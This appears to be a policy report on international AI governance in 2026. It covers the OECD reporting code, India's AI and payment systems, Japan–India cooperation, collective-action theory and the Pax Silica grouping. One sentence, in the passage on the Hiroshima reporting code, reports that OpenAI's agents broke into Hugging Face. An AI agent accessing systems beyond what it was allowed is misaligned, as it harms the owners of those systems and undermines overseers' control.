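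The reports are hard to compare. Among the first ones, ABEJA's ran to 10 pages and Amazon's to 23, according to a table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (2026) cites the same team's finding that the answers were general, uneven in scope and difficult to verify. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI. It still has no question about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

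A company that breaks the code faces little penalty. The OECD may remove it from a web page of participants if it reports late, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts against what it reported. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would have to expose false information or conduct that contradicts a report. OpenAI's second report appeared less than three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no procedure required anyone to compare the report with the incident. A false report might still expose a company to a lawsuit under ordinary consumer or investor law, which is probably a stronger reason for honesty than the risk of removal from the page.

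Many governments have found it easier to support the Hiroshima AI Process because it requires little of them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 69 countries and the EU as members of the process's Friends Group in August 2026. China is not a member. India and the United States are, although Trump objects to international interference in American models. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports that only 34 of the then 66 members attended the group's meeting in Tokyo in March. The plan they agreed on consists of voluntary workshops, studies and training (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Japan has given many countries a common vocabulary for describing AI risks, but it cannot make developers reduce them.

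### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The mission funds computing, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian models. Most of the processors belong to cloud companies, which the government invites to offer them at a fixed price. It then covers up to 40% of the cost for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies.

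By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 processors, nearly four times its original target, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees an hour for each. At that price, a start-up could rent 1,000 processors for thirty days for 47 million rupees, or roughly half a million dollars, which is cheap enough for a university or a young company to train a useful model. The pool is larger than Germany's JUPITER supercomputer but less than half the size of one planned European gigafactory, and many users share it.

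The mission chose twelve organisations to build Indian models. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 of the processors and presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. BharatGen, a project led by IIT Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for India's official languages. These models may well serve a farmer who speaks Marathi or Odia better than a larger American model would. Nobody has shown that they match the leading models in programming or science. Developers also trained them on American chips.

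A planned supercomputer shows how India combines foreign supply with domestic control. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement under which G42, a state-owned group from the United Arab Emirates, will build the machine in India with the American chip company Cerebras, using Emirati money and American chips. The data must stay in India under Indian rules. This gives India control over who uses the machine and what happens to the data, but India would still need American permission to replace the chips if the United States tightened its export controls.

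### India's digital public infrastructure

India has far more control over identity and payments than over AI models. Since 2009 the state has built digital public infrastructure, its term for shared systems that government bodies and private companies can both use. Aadhaar, the identity system, gives residents a twelve-digit number tied to their fingerprints and irises, and its operator has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers. A bank can use it to check a new customer's identity in seconds instead of collecting papers.

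The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, moves money between bank accounts. A customer scans a shop's code and enters a PIN in an app. The app sends the request to a central switch run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned non-profit company. The switch then sends a debit instruction to the customer's bank and a credit instruction to the shop's bank. Any approved app can reach any participating bank, so a small app does not have to build its own network. Since August 2025 the system has carried around 20 billion payments a month.

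Even here, two American-owned apps, PhonePe (controlled by Walmart) and Google Pay, handle more than 80% of UPI payments. NPCI wants to limit each app to 30% of the total, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadline because a sudden limit would disrupt payments for hundreds of millions of people. Still, both companies follow NPCI's technical and security rules, and NPCI could disconnect them.

This control may matter more as AI agents begin to shop for people. In October 2025 OpenAI began a trial with NPCI and the Indian company Razorpay that lets users pay through UPI inside ChatGPT. If such purchases become common, NPCI can decide how an agent proves that its user approved a payment and who bears the loss from an unapproved one. Foreign developers would have to accept those conditions or do without the country's main payment system, so India would be setting rules for AI agents without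 having trained a leading model.

### India's rules for AI

India's IT ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and recommend against a separate AI law for now. Regulators would apply existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and online content. The guidelines propose a group of officials from several ministries to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, a national database of AI incidents, and technical work by India's AI Safety Institute. Most of the safeguards are voluntary for companies.

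The government has been stricter with online platforms. In February 2026 it required labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. These rules don't require OpenAI or Google to test a model before release.

This caution fits India's diplomacy. Before the New Delhi summit, the researcher Ajey Lele wrote in The Wire that India favoured principles and guidelines over binding commitments, and would judge the summit's outcome by how many governments and companies supported it. Lele also warned against copying American or European rules, because they might neglect the concerns of countries with less technology.

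### Whether India's scale gives it bargaining power

Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India, about one in nine of its internet users, used ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, counts nearly six million technology workers in the country. Whether these users and workers give India power depends on whether it can win concessions by threatening to withhold access to them.

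In payments, India has made a foreign company follow its data rules. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian transaction data only in India. Mastercard had not complied by July 2021, so the bank stopped it from signing up new customers. The bank lifted the ban eleven months later, after Mastercard complied. Mastercard had valuable business in India, and if it left, Indians could still pay by UPI or with RuPay, a domestic card.

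The Indian government has been less successful with AI. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to obtain permission before offering untested AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry withdrew the demand two weeks later. In April 2025 India also abolished a 6% tax on advertising bought from foreign internet companies while it sought a trade agreement with Washington. The ministry withdrew its demand largely because Indian companies complained, so the episode is weak evidence of whether American developers would have refused to comply. The tax repeal is clearer evidence that the United States can use trade to protect its technology companies.

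India's users also bring in little money so far. OpenAI offered Indians a free year of its cheaper subscription from November 2025, and Google gave customers of the telephone company Jio eighteen months of its paid Gemini plan. The companies evidently expect these users to be worth more later, so they would be reluctant to leave. But they would resist costly rules less if they already earned a lot in India. India also has no domestic substitute for a frontier model, whereas it had one for Mastercard, and its programmers would be among the first to suffer if the best models became unavailable there.

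Data centres may improve India's position. Lele counts $67.5 billion in recent commitments from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and expects the companies to want favourable policies in return. The government's February 2026 budget already offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. In what political economists call the "obsolescing bargain", a government offers generous terms to attract a mine or factory, then often gains the upper hand once the investor can no longer move it. This applies only partly to data centres, because the land and power lines must stay in India but the owner has to replace the processors every few years and could install the next ones elsewhere.

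India would find it even harder to use its engineers as leverage. Many work in India for American companies, which would suffer if those engineers stopped working, but so would the engineers themselves and the Indian economy. They help India more by attracting investment and giving the country the skills to adapt open-weight models.

On this evidence, India is a pole in digital payments, where it can refuse a foreign company and carry on without it, but it is mostly a market for frontier models. In December 2025, a government committee proposed that AI developers pay Indian authors and publishers a share of revenue for training on their work. The scheme would be one test of whether India's position is changing, because developers would have to decide whether the Indian market was worth the payment.

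### Cooperation between Japan and India in 2026

Japan and India are natural partners because they lack different things. The Week (2026) reports that Japan wanted to rely less on American and Chinese AI when it began an AI initiative with India in August 2025, so this aim predates the American cut-off of June 2026. Officials held the first AI Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai on 21 April 2026. They discussed joint research, jobs for Indian specialists and AI for industry, and agreed to meet next in Japan, according to PTI's *First India-Japan AI Strategic Dialogue held; both sides seek avenues of cooperation* (2026).

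Prime Ministers Takaichi Sanae and Narendra Modi took this up themselves in New Delhi on 2 July. They agreed to continue the dialogues, and their officials and companies signed three memoranda on AI. India's Prime Minister's Office describes what each is for. The first links the IndiaAI Mission with METI's GENIAC programme to introduce companies and give joint projects access to computing. Under the second, IIT Bombay and BharatGen will work with Japan's National Institute of Informatics on models for scientific reasoning. The third is between Sarvam and Preferred Networks and covers everything from chips to applications.

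The Week also cites reports that Japan will let India use a government supercomputer in return for help with Japan's shortage of software workers. The official description of the METI memorandum mentions only "access to computing resources" for joint projects, without specifying a machine or number of hours.

Less than three weeks after Washington withdrew Anthropic's frontier models from every foreign user, the leaders also wrote that controlled release and trusted access to such models should be "attentive to the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". This passage of the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention the United States, but no other government had recently cut off such access. The passage records a shared complaint, to which neither country attached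 a consequence.

Japan has opened similar talks with France and Malaysia. It held its first high-level dialogue with France in Paris on 19 June, a week after the American order. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) records that the two sides discussed how a country can keep operating AI by itself, and that companies such as SoftBank and Sakana AI joined a second session. Japan met with Malaysia on 16 July. *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a Kyodo story published by the South China Morning Post, links these efforts to Japan's wish to depend less on American and Chinese companies and to sell its own technology abroad.

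| Partner | Agreed by July 2026 | Still an intention |
|---|---|---|
| **India** | Regular AI dialogues; three memoranda on AI companies, computing and language models | 500 Indian AI specialists in Japan by 2030; cooperation on data centres, processors and chips |
| **France** | A high-level dialogue, to continue | Joint work on security uses of AI and in poorer countries |
| **Malaysia** | Regular contact between Japan's embassy and a Malaysian digital agency; matching of companies | Specific joint projects; wider cooperation on AI governance and security |

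The governments have mostly settled who will talk to whom. The Japan–India statement on AI sets no budget, number of processors or date for a joint model. Even if Japan recruits the 500 Indian specialists it is aiming for, they will make up fewer than one in ten thousand of India's technology workers. Japan's talks with Malaysia face a further problem, which arose after Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *1st Meeting of the Japan-Malaysia AI Platform* (2026). Since November, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, and Japan has no leading AI processor to offer instead.

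The memoranda between research groups are the most likely to produce results soon. Sarvam and Preferred Networks need no further agreement between governments to share methods for training small models in languages that American developers neglect. A joint model might give both countries a better fallback, but it would not match frontier models because neither partner has enough computing power.

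### Japan's alliance and India's freedom

Japan has more leverage than India but less freedom to use it. American chip companies would struggle without Japanese photoresist, film and coating equipment. However, Japan relies on the United States for its defence and hosts some 50,000 American troops, so a Japanese embargo is hard to imagine. The alliance has brought benefits, such as Japan's exemption from some American equipment controls in December 2024, but it did not spare Japanese users in June 2026.

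India has no mutual defence treaty with Washington and keeps more options open. It buys Russian oil and weapons, belongs to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia, and has joined the American-led Pax Silica, as Japan has. In January 2025 its IT minister said that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's open-weight model, even though India had banned many Chinese apps. A government that can plausibly turn to other suppliers should get better offers from each. But in August 2025 the United States doubled its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, citing India's purchases of Russian oil.

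If Washington withdrew frontier models again, India could threaten to favour other suppliers in a market that American companies hope will grow. Japan could offer more help with chip supplies, or quietly slow approval of particular exports. Either country might win an exemption for its own hospitals and banks. Washington would find it harder to divide them if they asked for access together, but the July statement does not commit either to rejecting a separate deal.

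## Why small groups agree more easily and whom they leave out

If Japan and India jointly pressed Washington to guarantee access to frontier models, other American allies would probably gain too, so they could stay quiet and let Tokyo and New Delhi risk annoying the United States. Economists call this free riding. A few governments can prevent it more easily than a hundred can, which is one reason small groups reach agreements that large ones do not.

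### Why groups fail to serve their common interest

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain. The argument concerns collective goods, also called public goods, which a group cannot keep any of its members from enjoying. A member who contributes to such a good gets only part of the benefit, and the rest goes to the other members, including any who contributed nothing.

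The severity of the problem depends on the group. In what Olson calls a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would bear the whole burden alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would do that, but the members are few enough to notice who is not contributing, and they may succeed if they organise. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody contributes without a selective incentive, meaning a reward for those who contribute or a punishment for those who do not.

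Small groups also divide costs unfairly. The largest member wants the most of the shared good and pays for it, which leaves the smaller members little reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and thought it might explain why large countries carried so much of the cost of NATO and the UN.

The book's evidence that small groups work better is only suggestive. In one large bank, committees that took action had 6.5 members on average, and those that did not had 14. But the bank's secretary said that it kept committees small when it wanted action, so the task may have determined the size. In a controlled experiment, groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve. This is stronger evidence that size affects performance, but the setting was very different from diplomacy.

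### A model with four contributors

Suppose that twenty states could each help to find and fix flaws in software that all of them use. A contribution costs the state that makes it an amount c, and gives each of the twenty states, including the contributor, a benefit b. If k states contribute, each contributor's net gain is:

**kb − c**

Each of the other states gets kb and contributes nothing. The group's members are better off contributing than having no agreement if kb is greater than c. With b = 2 and c = 7, three contributors would each lose 1. Four contributors would each gain 1, and the sixteen outsiders would then get 8 each.

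No state would contribute by itself, because it would give up 7 to get back 2. In a group of four, each member gains 1 and knows that if it left, the agreement would no longer be worthwhile for the other three. If they would then stop contributing, the member that left would gain nothing, so it stays. In a group of five, each member gains 3, but one that left would get 8, because the other four would still be better off continuing. Unless the members can punish whoever leaves, the group tends to shrink back to four.

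Four contributors are enough for an agreement but produce far less than the states could achieve together. If all twenty contributed, each would gain 33, for a total of 660. With four contributors, the total gain is 132, a fifth as much, and 128 of that goes to the sixteen states that don't contribute.

Bargaining also takes more effort as a group grows. If every pair of governments has to settle something, n governments need n(n−1)/2 deals, which is 6 for four governments, 190 for twenty and 18,528 for all 193 UN members. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, note that large countries put up with free riders in world trade talks because separate deals with everyone would be even more burdensome. The number of pairs matters most when governments negotiate separately, for instance over whether to accept each other's tests of AI models, since twenty governments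 can adopt a common text with only twenty signatures.

The result for four states can fail in several ways. If members cannot check on one another, a state can pretend to contribute. If a member expects an outsider to take its place, it may leave. Outsiders may also undo part of the group's work. If that cuts b from 2 to 1.5, the group needs five members instead of four.

The model also assumes that outsiders benefit, which is often untrue. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on controls over chipmaking equipment, but those controls were meant to hold China back.

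A group's purpose affects how many members it wants. Olson points out that firms that keep a price high want as few competitors as possible, because each sale one firm makes is a sale another loses. A lobbying association welcomes new members, who share the costs without reducing anyone's benefit. Similarly, governments that share scarce chips or a commercial lead have reason to keep others out, while governments that want to reduce a common danger have reason to let them in. An AI agreement that tries to do both will have trouble deciding whom to admit.

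### From one leading power to a few

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American political scientists thought that cooperation depended on a single dominant state, or hegemon. According to Webb and Krasner's summary of this view in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), an open and stable world economy is most likely when one state dominates. In collective action terms, the world is then a privileged group, because the hegemon gains enough from such an economy to provide it alone.

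The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that cooperation could survive the hegemon's decline, because a small group of states could take over its role. Changing the model's numbers shows how this might even improve matters. Suppose only four states can contribute, and each contribution still costs 7. One large state gets a benefit of 8 from each contribution, while the others get 2. The large state contributes alone, for a net gain of 1. The other three get 2 each without contributing. They have no reason to join, even as a group, because their three contributions would bring each of them only 6 more at a cost of 7.

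If the large state weakens and gets only 4 from each contribution, it will no longer act alone. The others must then choose between getting nothing and joining an agreement among all four, in which each of them gains 1 and the large state gains 9. The three smaller contributors do slightly worse than when they were free riding, but there is four times as much of the good, and every outsider gets 8 instead of 2.

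Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but thought his argument for this was ill-founded and proposed another model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, offers a possible historical example, arguing that a group of great powers replaced the United States as hegemon in the mid-1970s, when what became the G7 began to meet. All its members were American allies or partners, so the case is weak evidence that rivals such as the United States and China could share that role.

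The strength of the leading state may also affect the kind of group it forms. In the model by Stone and colleagues, the leader decides how much effort to demand from other countries, knowing that some will refuse if it demands too much. A very strong leader forms a narrow coalition that contributes a lot and builds institutions, while a weaker one forms a broader coalition that contributes less. If this applies to AI, a smaller American lead would bring more states under common rules but make those rules less demanding. However, the model assumes that the leader wants the public good to be provided, which is doubtful for frontier-model safety while the Trump administration rejects international supervision of American developers.

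### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

Adding up contributions makes sense for only some problems. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that other public goods depend on whoever does most or whoever does least. Suppose that five states make efforts of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 1:

| The good depends on | AI example | Level supplied | If the strongest state goes from 9 to 12 | If the weakest state goes from 1 to 3 |
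|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effort** | Finding and fixing flaws in shared software | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| **Best effort** | A reliable test for dangerous abilities, published for everyone | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| **Weakest effort** | Keeping thieves from a dangerous model that all five states host | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When a good depends only on the single best effort, a small group or even one laboratory can supply it. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) made this case for clean technology. Six countries accounted for about 85% of the world's research spending, so a club of innovators would be fairly easy to organise. The same should be true of methods for testing AI models. The main risk is that the group keeps its methods to itself.

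If safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, a small group cannot provide it while outsiders can build dangerous systems. Keohane and Victor describe a similar difficulty with cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which one country might do without asking anyone. The problem in that case is stopping states from acting, rather than getting them to act as with emissions.

The value of a small group's agreement depends largely on how many states outside it can do harm. The United States and China account for nearly all frontier training, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier developers at any one time. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Unless the agreement also stopped developers from publishing dangerous models, people everywhere would soon be able to run them. The agreement might still be worth having, because those months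 would give hospitals and banks time to strengthen their defences.

Excluding poor states makes little sense when the good depends on the weakest effort. Further spending by the strongest state achieves nothing, as the table shows, while a small improvement by the weakest helps everyone. Rich states would do better to pay for that improvement, and they can hardly do so well without talking to the weakest state's government.

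### Many clubs instead of one treaty

Keohane and Victor give several reasons why two decades of attempts at one comprehensive climate treaty produced a regime complex instead. Climate change is many problems, from measuring emissions to paying for flood defences, and they don't all require the same states to cooperate. States with similar interests also form clubs and then protect the benefits. And the governments that act first build institutions to suit themselves and later resist changing them.

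They also describe four situations in which states will protect a shared resource despite the temptation to free ride:

- **Profit from moving first.** A company may develop clean technology because it expects to dominate the market.
- **Side benefits at home.** A government that cuts soot to slow warming also gets cleaner air. In AI, a developer that protects its model weights also protects its trade secrets.
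- **Exclusion from something valuable.** States or companies that ignore the rules lose access to a port or a market.
- **A few parties who can watch each other.** Each can respond if another cheats.

The North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911 is an example of a few parties watching each other. Its four members, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada), banned hunting at sea, and the countries that owned the breeding islands gave the others a share of the skins. Four members were enough because nobody else hunted these seals in large numbers. An AI agreement would have enough members only if it included everyone able to train or spread a dangerous model.

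A regime complex lets states join some agreements without accepting all of them, and lets one part change while the others stay as they are. It can also produce contradictory rules, extra chances to block action and a race to the weakest standard. Keohane and Victor therefore suggest judging a regime complex by whether:

- its parts fit together;
- outsiders can hold it to account;
- members comply with rules that actually help;
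- the rules are clear;
- the arrangement would survive a shock;
- the rules match the science and can change with it.

They thought climate governance from 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six.

Their case for regime complexes is modest. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Keohane (2010) wrote that the best possible comprehensive regime would be better, but that regime complexes were the best available under the political circumstances.

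Small clubs can also agree easily on things they then fail to do. Keohane and Victor cite the G20's 2009 agreement to reduce fossil fuel subsidies as an example of progress. In 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, global subsidies for fossil fuel consumption exceeded $1 trillion for the first time. High energy prices caused much of that rise, but the agreement did not prevent it.

### One institution or several

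In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other treaties to weigh six considerations about whether AI should have a single umbrella institution. Centralised governance in this sense need not be concentrated, because one world body could give every state an equal vote. Governance can also be concentrated without a central institution, if a dozen separate bodies all follow the same power.

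**Political power** is a reason to prefer a central body, because other institutions have to respect such a body. After governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO), negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Treaties without a common authority can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. But a central body's power can also weaken rules on subjects outside its remit, as the WTO's did with environmental treaties.

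Governing through many forums can also be inefficient. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, reports and staff, a problem lawyers call "treaty congestion". A government with three AI specialists cannot follow the UN, the OECD and several standards bodies at once, so having many forums can shut out small states and campaign groups even if every forum is open to them.

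The main arguments against a central body are that it is slow to reach agreement and may be hard to change once established. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%, though the number of parties does not explain the whole delay because these talks also covered services and patents. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, a total about as long as OpenAI has existed. The International Labour Organization, a long-established body, had difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s.

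Stricter treaties tend to attract fewer members, which is a particular problem for a treaty meant to be both powerful and universal. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice, and the other members still have the weaker agreement.

**Forum shopping** means choosing or creating the institution most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries did not want a UN trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, so they moved the subject first to a specialised agency and then into trade talks, despite protests from developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Weaker parties can do it too. Campaigners and sympathetic governments left stalled talks on landmines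 and produced the Ottawa Treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Rival powers can use the same method against each other. Klein and Patrick warn that states dissatisfied with existing institutions may set up alternatives that undermine them, and that this is most common between strategic adversaries. China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation could become an example.

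Policy coordination could favor either a central body or separate institutions. A central body can prevent conflicting rules, but separate institutions sometimes learn to coordinate without one. World trade rules began as one general agreement and many regional and sectoral ones, which gradually came together in the WTO over almost half a century. AI regulators have less time, and rules on computing power affect nearly every use of AI, so separate bodies would soon interfere with each other.

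Governments may not need a common institution to adopt similar policies. In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu used software to find shared topics in national and UN documents on AI. They conclude that the leading states are less clearly in the lead than many theories assume. But a strategy document shows what a government chose to write about, and a country can publish an original strategy without being able to influence an American developer.

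Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be valuable, but that a badly designed one might be worse than having many separate bodies. Their list of considerations is more useful as a set of questions than as a forecast, because each is supported by only one or two cases, mostly from trade and the environment. They also concede that the underlying problem may be geopolitical. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were strong partly because the United States wanted them to be. In 2026, the United States does not want an equivalent for frontier models, so a universal body with strict rules is not an option.

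### Legitimacy against speed

Many people believe that those affected by a rule should have a say in it. The principle is attractive but hard to apply to AI, because frontier models affect almost everyone, and a rule that needs everyone's consent will rarely pass.

A further, practical argument for wide participation is that outsiders would put different subjects on the agenda. A small group of rich states could write excellent safety rules without ever discussing what a health ministry in Sierra Leone most wanted. Klein and Patrick write that international talks have paid more attention to AI's dangers than to its benefits, and suggest this may be because few policymakers from poorer countries took part in the main initiatives. Governments made capacity-building a priority before the UN's Geneva meeting, which fits this explanation.

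Defenders of small groups reply that universal bodies are slow and that a determined minority can capture them. Keohane and Victor report that the UN climate convention had no formal voting procedure for years because adopting one required unanimity and oil exporters refused. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to gain industrialised-country status under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could join carbon markets, but the rules kept it out. Developing countries and China still attacked attempts to work in smaller groups, even as the official talks made little progress.

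The reply is more persuasive about speed than about capture. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and think that a single body may be cheaper to lobby. They add that powerful states and companies can send people to every meeting of a scattered system, which small states cannot. Members of a small group can also write rules that suit their own companies, with nobody present who would object.

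Outsiders can have a say without a vote. Keohane and Victor use a definition of accountability under which outsiders can hold decision-makers to a standard, judge whether they met it and penalize them if they did not. A small group could accept this scrutiny and still act quickly, but it would have to let outsiders impose a real penalty, and few clubs have chosen to do that.

### Whether states comply with rules they did not write

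Supporters of wide participation often add that excluded states will not obey the rules a small group sets. If so, small groups lose much of their advantage, because a quick agreement is of little use when most of the world ignores it. The evidence is mixed, and most of it is about a slightly different question.

Shipping provides the best-known case of successful pressure. According to Keohane and Victor, compliance rose sharply after governments adopted the MARPOL convention against ship pollution in the 1970s, because violators could lose access to major ports. The threat of exclusion can therefore work, but this case does not show that states accept rules they had no part in writing, since the shipping nations had seats in the UN maritime organisation where governments negotiated MARPOL.

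The Basel rules on bank capital are a closer comparison, since most of the countries that adopted them had no part in writing them. Many adopted them partly because international investors expected it. But the political economist Andrew Walter found that after the financial crisis of 1997–98, several East Asian governments adopted international financial standards and then enforced them loosely.

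India took part in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty but openly refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. Supplier countries cut off most nuclear trade with it, then made an exception for it in 2008. Unfairness was probably not India's only reason for refusing, since it also had a security motive after China tested its first bomb in 1964.

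Experiments can separate the effect of having a say from other causes. In a 2010 study by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, participants voted on whether to change the rules of a game so that cooperation paid better, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The same rule increased cooperation more when the participants had chosen it than when the computer imposed it. The effect may be larger or smaller among states, because the participants were individuals playing for small sums, while a government has ministries, companies and voters to satisfy.

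These cases suggest that outsiders follow rules when refusing would do them serious harm and inspectors can see whether they comply. Outsiders who think a rule is unfair are more likely to evade it, but they don't always do so. In AI, the nearest equivalent to a port is access to advanced chips, cloud computing or a large market. A small group that controls these can probably make a data-centre owner in Malaysia report its customers. It would have much more trouble stopping someone from running a model they have already downloaded. It would need help from the local government, which has more reason to cooperate if it had some part in making the rule.

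## Agreements among a few governments

The governments that control most of the AI supply chain have begun to form small groups to protect it. The most prominent is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the whole chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Members have so far made very few enforceable commitments to one another.

### How Pax Silica grew

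Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the founding Pax Silica declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, attended the launch only as a guest, as did the EU and Canada (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Ten more signatories joined in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and The National (2026) reported a total of 24.

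Besides the Europeans, the June group included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. None of these five makes advanced processors, but Chile and Argentina mine lithium, Kazakhstan has rare metals, and Panama has the canal.

A government joins by signing the declaration. The declaration contains no admission procedure, and in practice Washington decides whom to invite. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the arrangement as "hub-and-spoke", because partners sign the common declaration and also make their own agreements with the United States. A hub-and-spoke group of 24 members needs only the 23 pairs that include the United States, out of a possible 276. This spares Washington much of the bargaining that slows large groups, but it leaves the other members without a regular way to bargain together.

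India was not at the launch, but the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced an invitation in January, and India signed at the New Delhi summit in February. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that much of the Indian press described a semiconductor group, and others called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, although the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips. India has more to offer an AI group than a chip group because it has millions of software workers but makes no leading processors.

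### The French objection

The EU took longer to join. On 27 March, member states' ambassadors did not authorise the Commission to open talks with Washington because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France had called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. French diplomats denied that France was alone, telling Agence Europe in *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) that seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* interprets the dispute as less about chips than about who sets the terms for the technology Europe depends on.

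Assurances settled the matter. Member states accepted that the declaration was not legally binding and that cooperation was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union". The Commission also received a commitment that Pax Silica would not duplicate or replace the G7's work, Agence Europe reports. These added to the informal guarantees France obtained about export controls on ASML's machines.

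The ambassadors approved EU participation without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June, when Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone in Europe.

### What members did not receive

The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the technologies on which its signatories want to work together, but they promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The text does not provide for votes, a budget, a dispute procedure or penalties, so a member that loses access to a chip or a model has no commitment it can enforce.

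Two events in 2026 suggest that membership in Pax Silica offers little protection. In June, the order against Anthropic cut off users in Japan, India and Britain, although all three governments had already joined. In November, Singapore signed a further Pax Silica declaration, and four days later the United States began requiring a licence to export advanced chips there. Washington's worries about smuggling may justify the requirement, but it did not exempt Singapore, a founding member.

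Pax Silica has also produced little visible spending. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The most concrete project is the Silicon Highway, a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. It would combine customs declarations with shipping records, use AI to identify risky shipments, and give qualifying cargo faster treatment. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner by 17 November, and the public notice listed the programme's estimated total funding as $0.

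If the system works, it could give companies a reason to follow Pax Silica's rules, because those that did not qualify would wait longer at the port. Whoever decides which shippers to trust would then have influence over trade. The State Department has not yet settled how an excluded company could correct a mistake.

### The November accord on AI technology

The agreement among nine governments that the Financial Times reported in November is part of Pax Silica and is officially called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to a State Department release summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), governments signed it on 15 November at a Pax Silica "Founders Retreat" organised by Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative.

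The State Department lists ten signatories: the seven founders of Pax Silica, plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The count of nine that EconoTimes relayed probably comes from an earlier list. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story names the same governments except Singapore.

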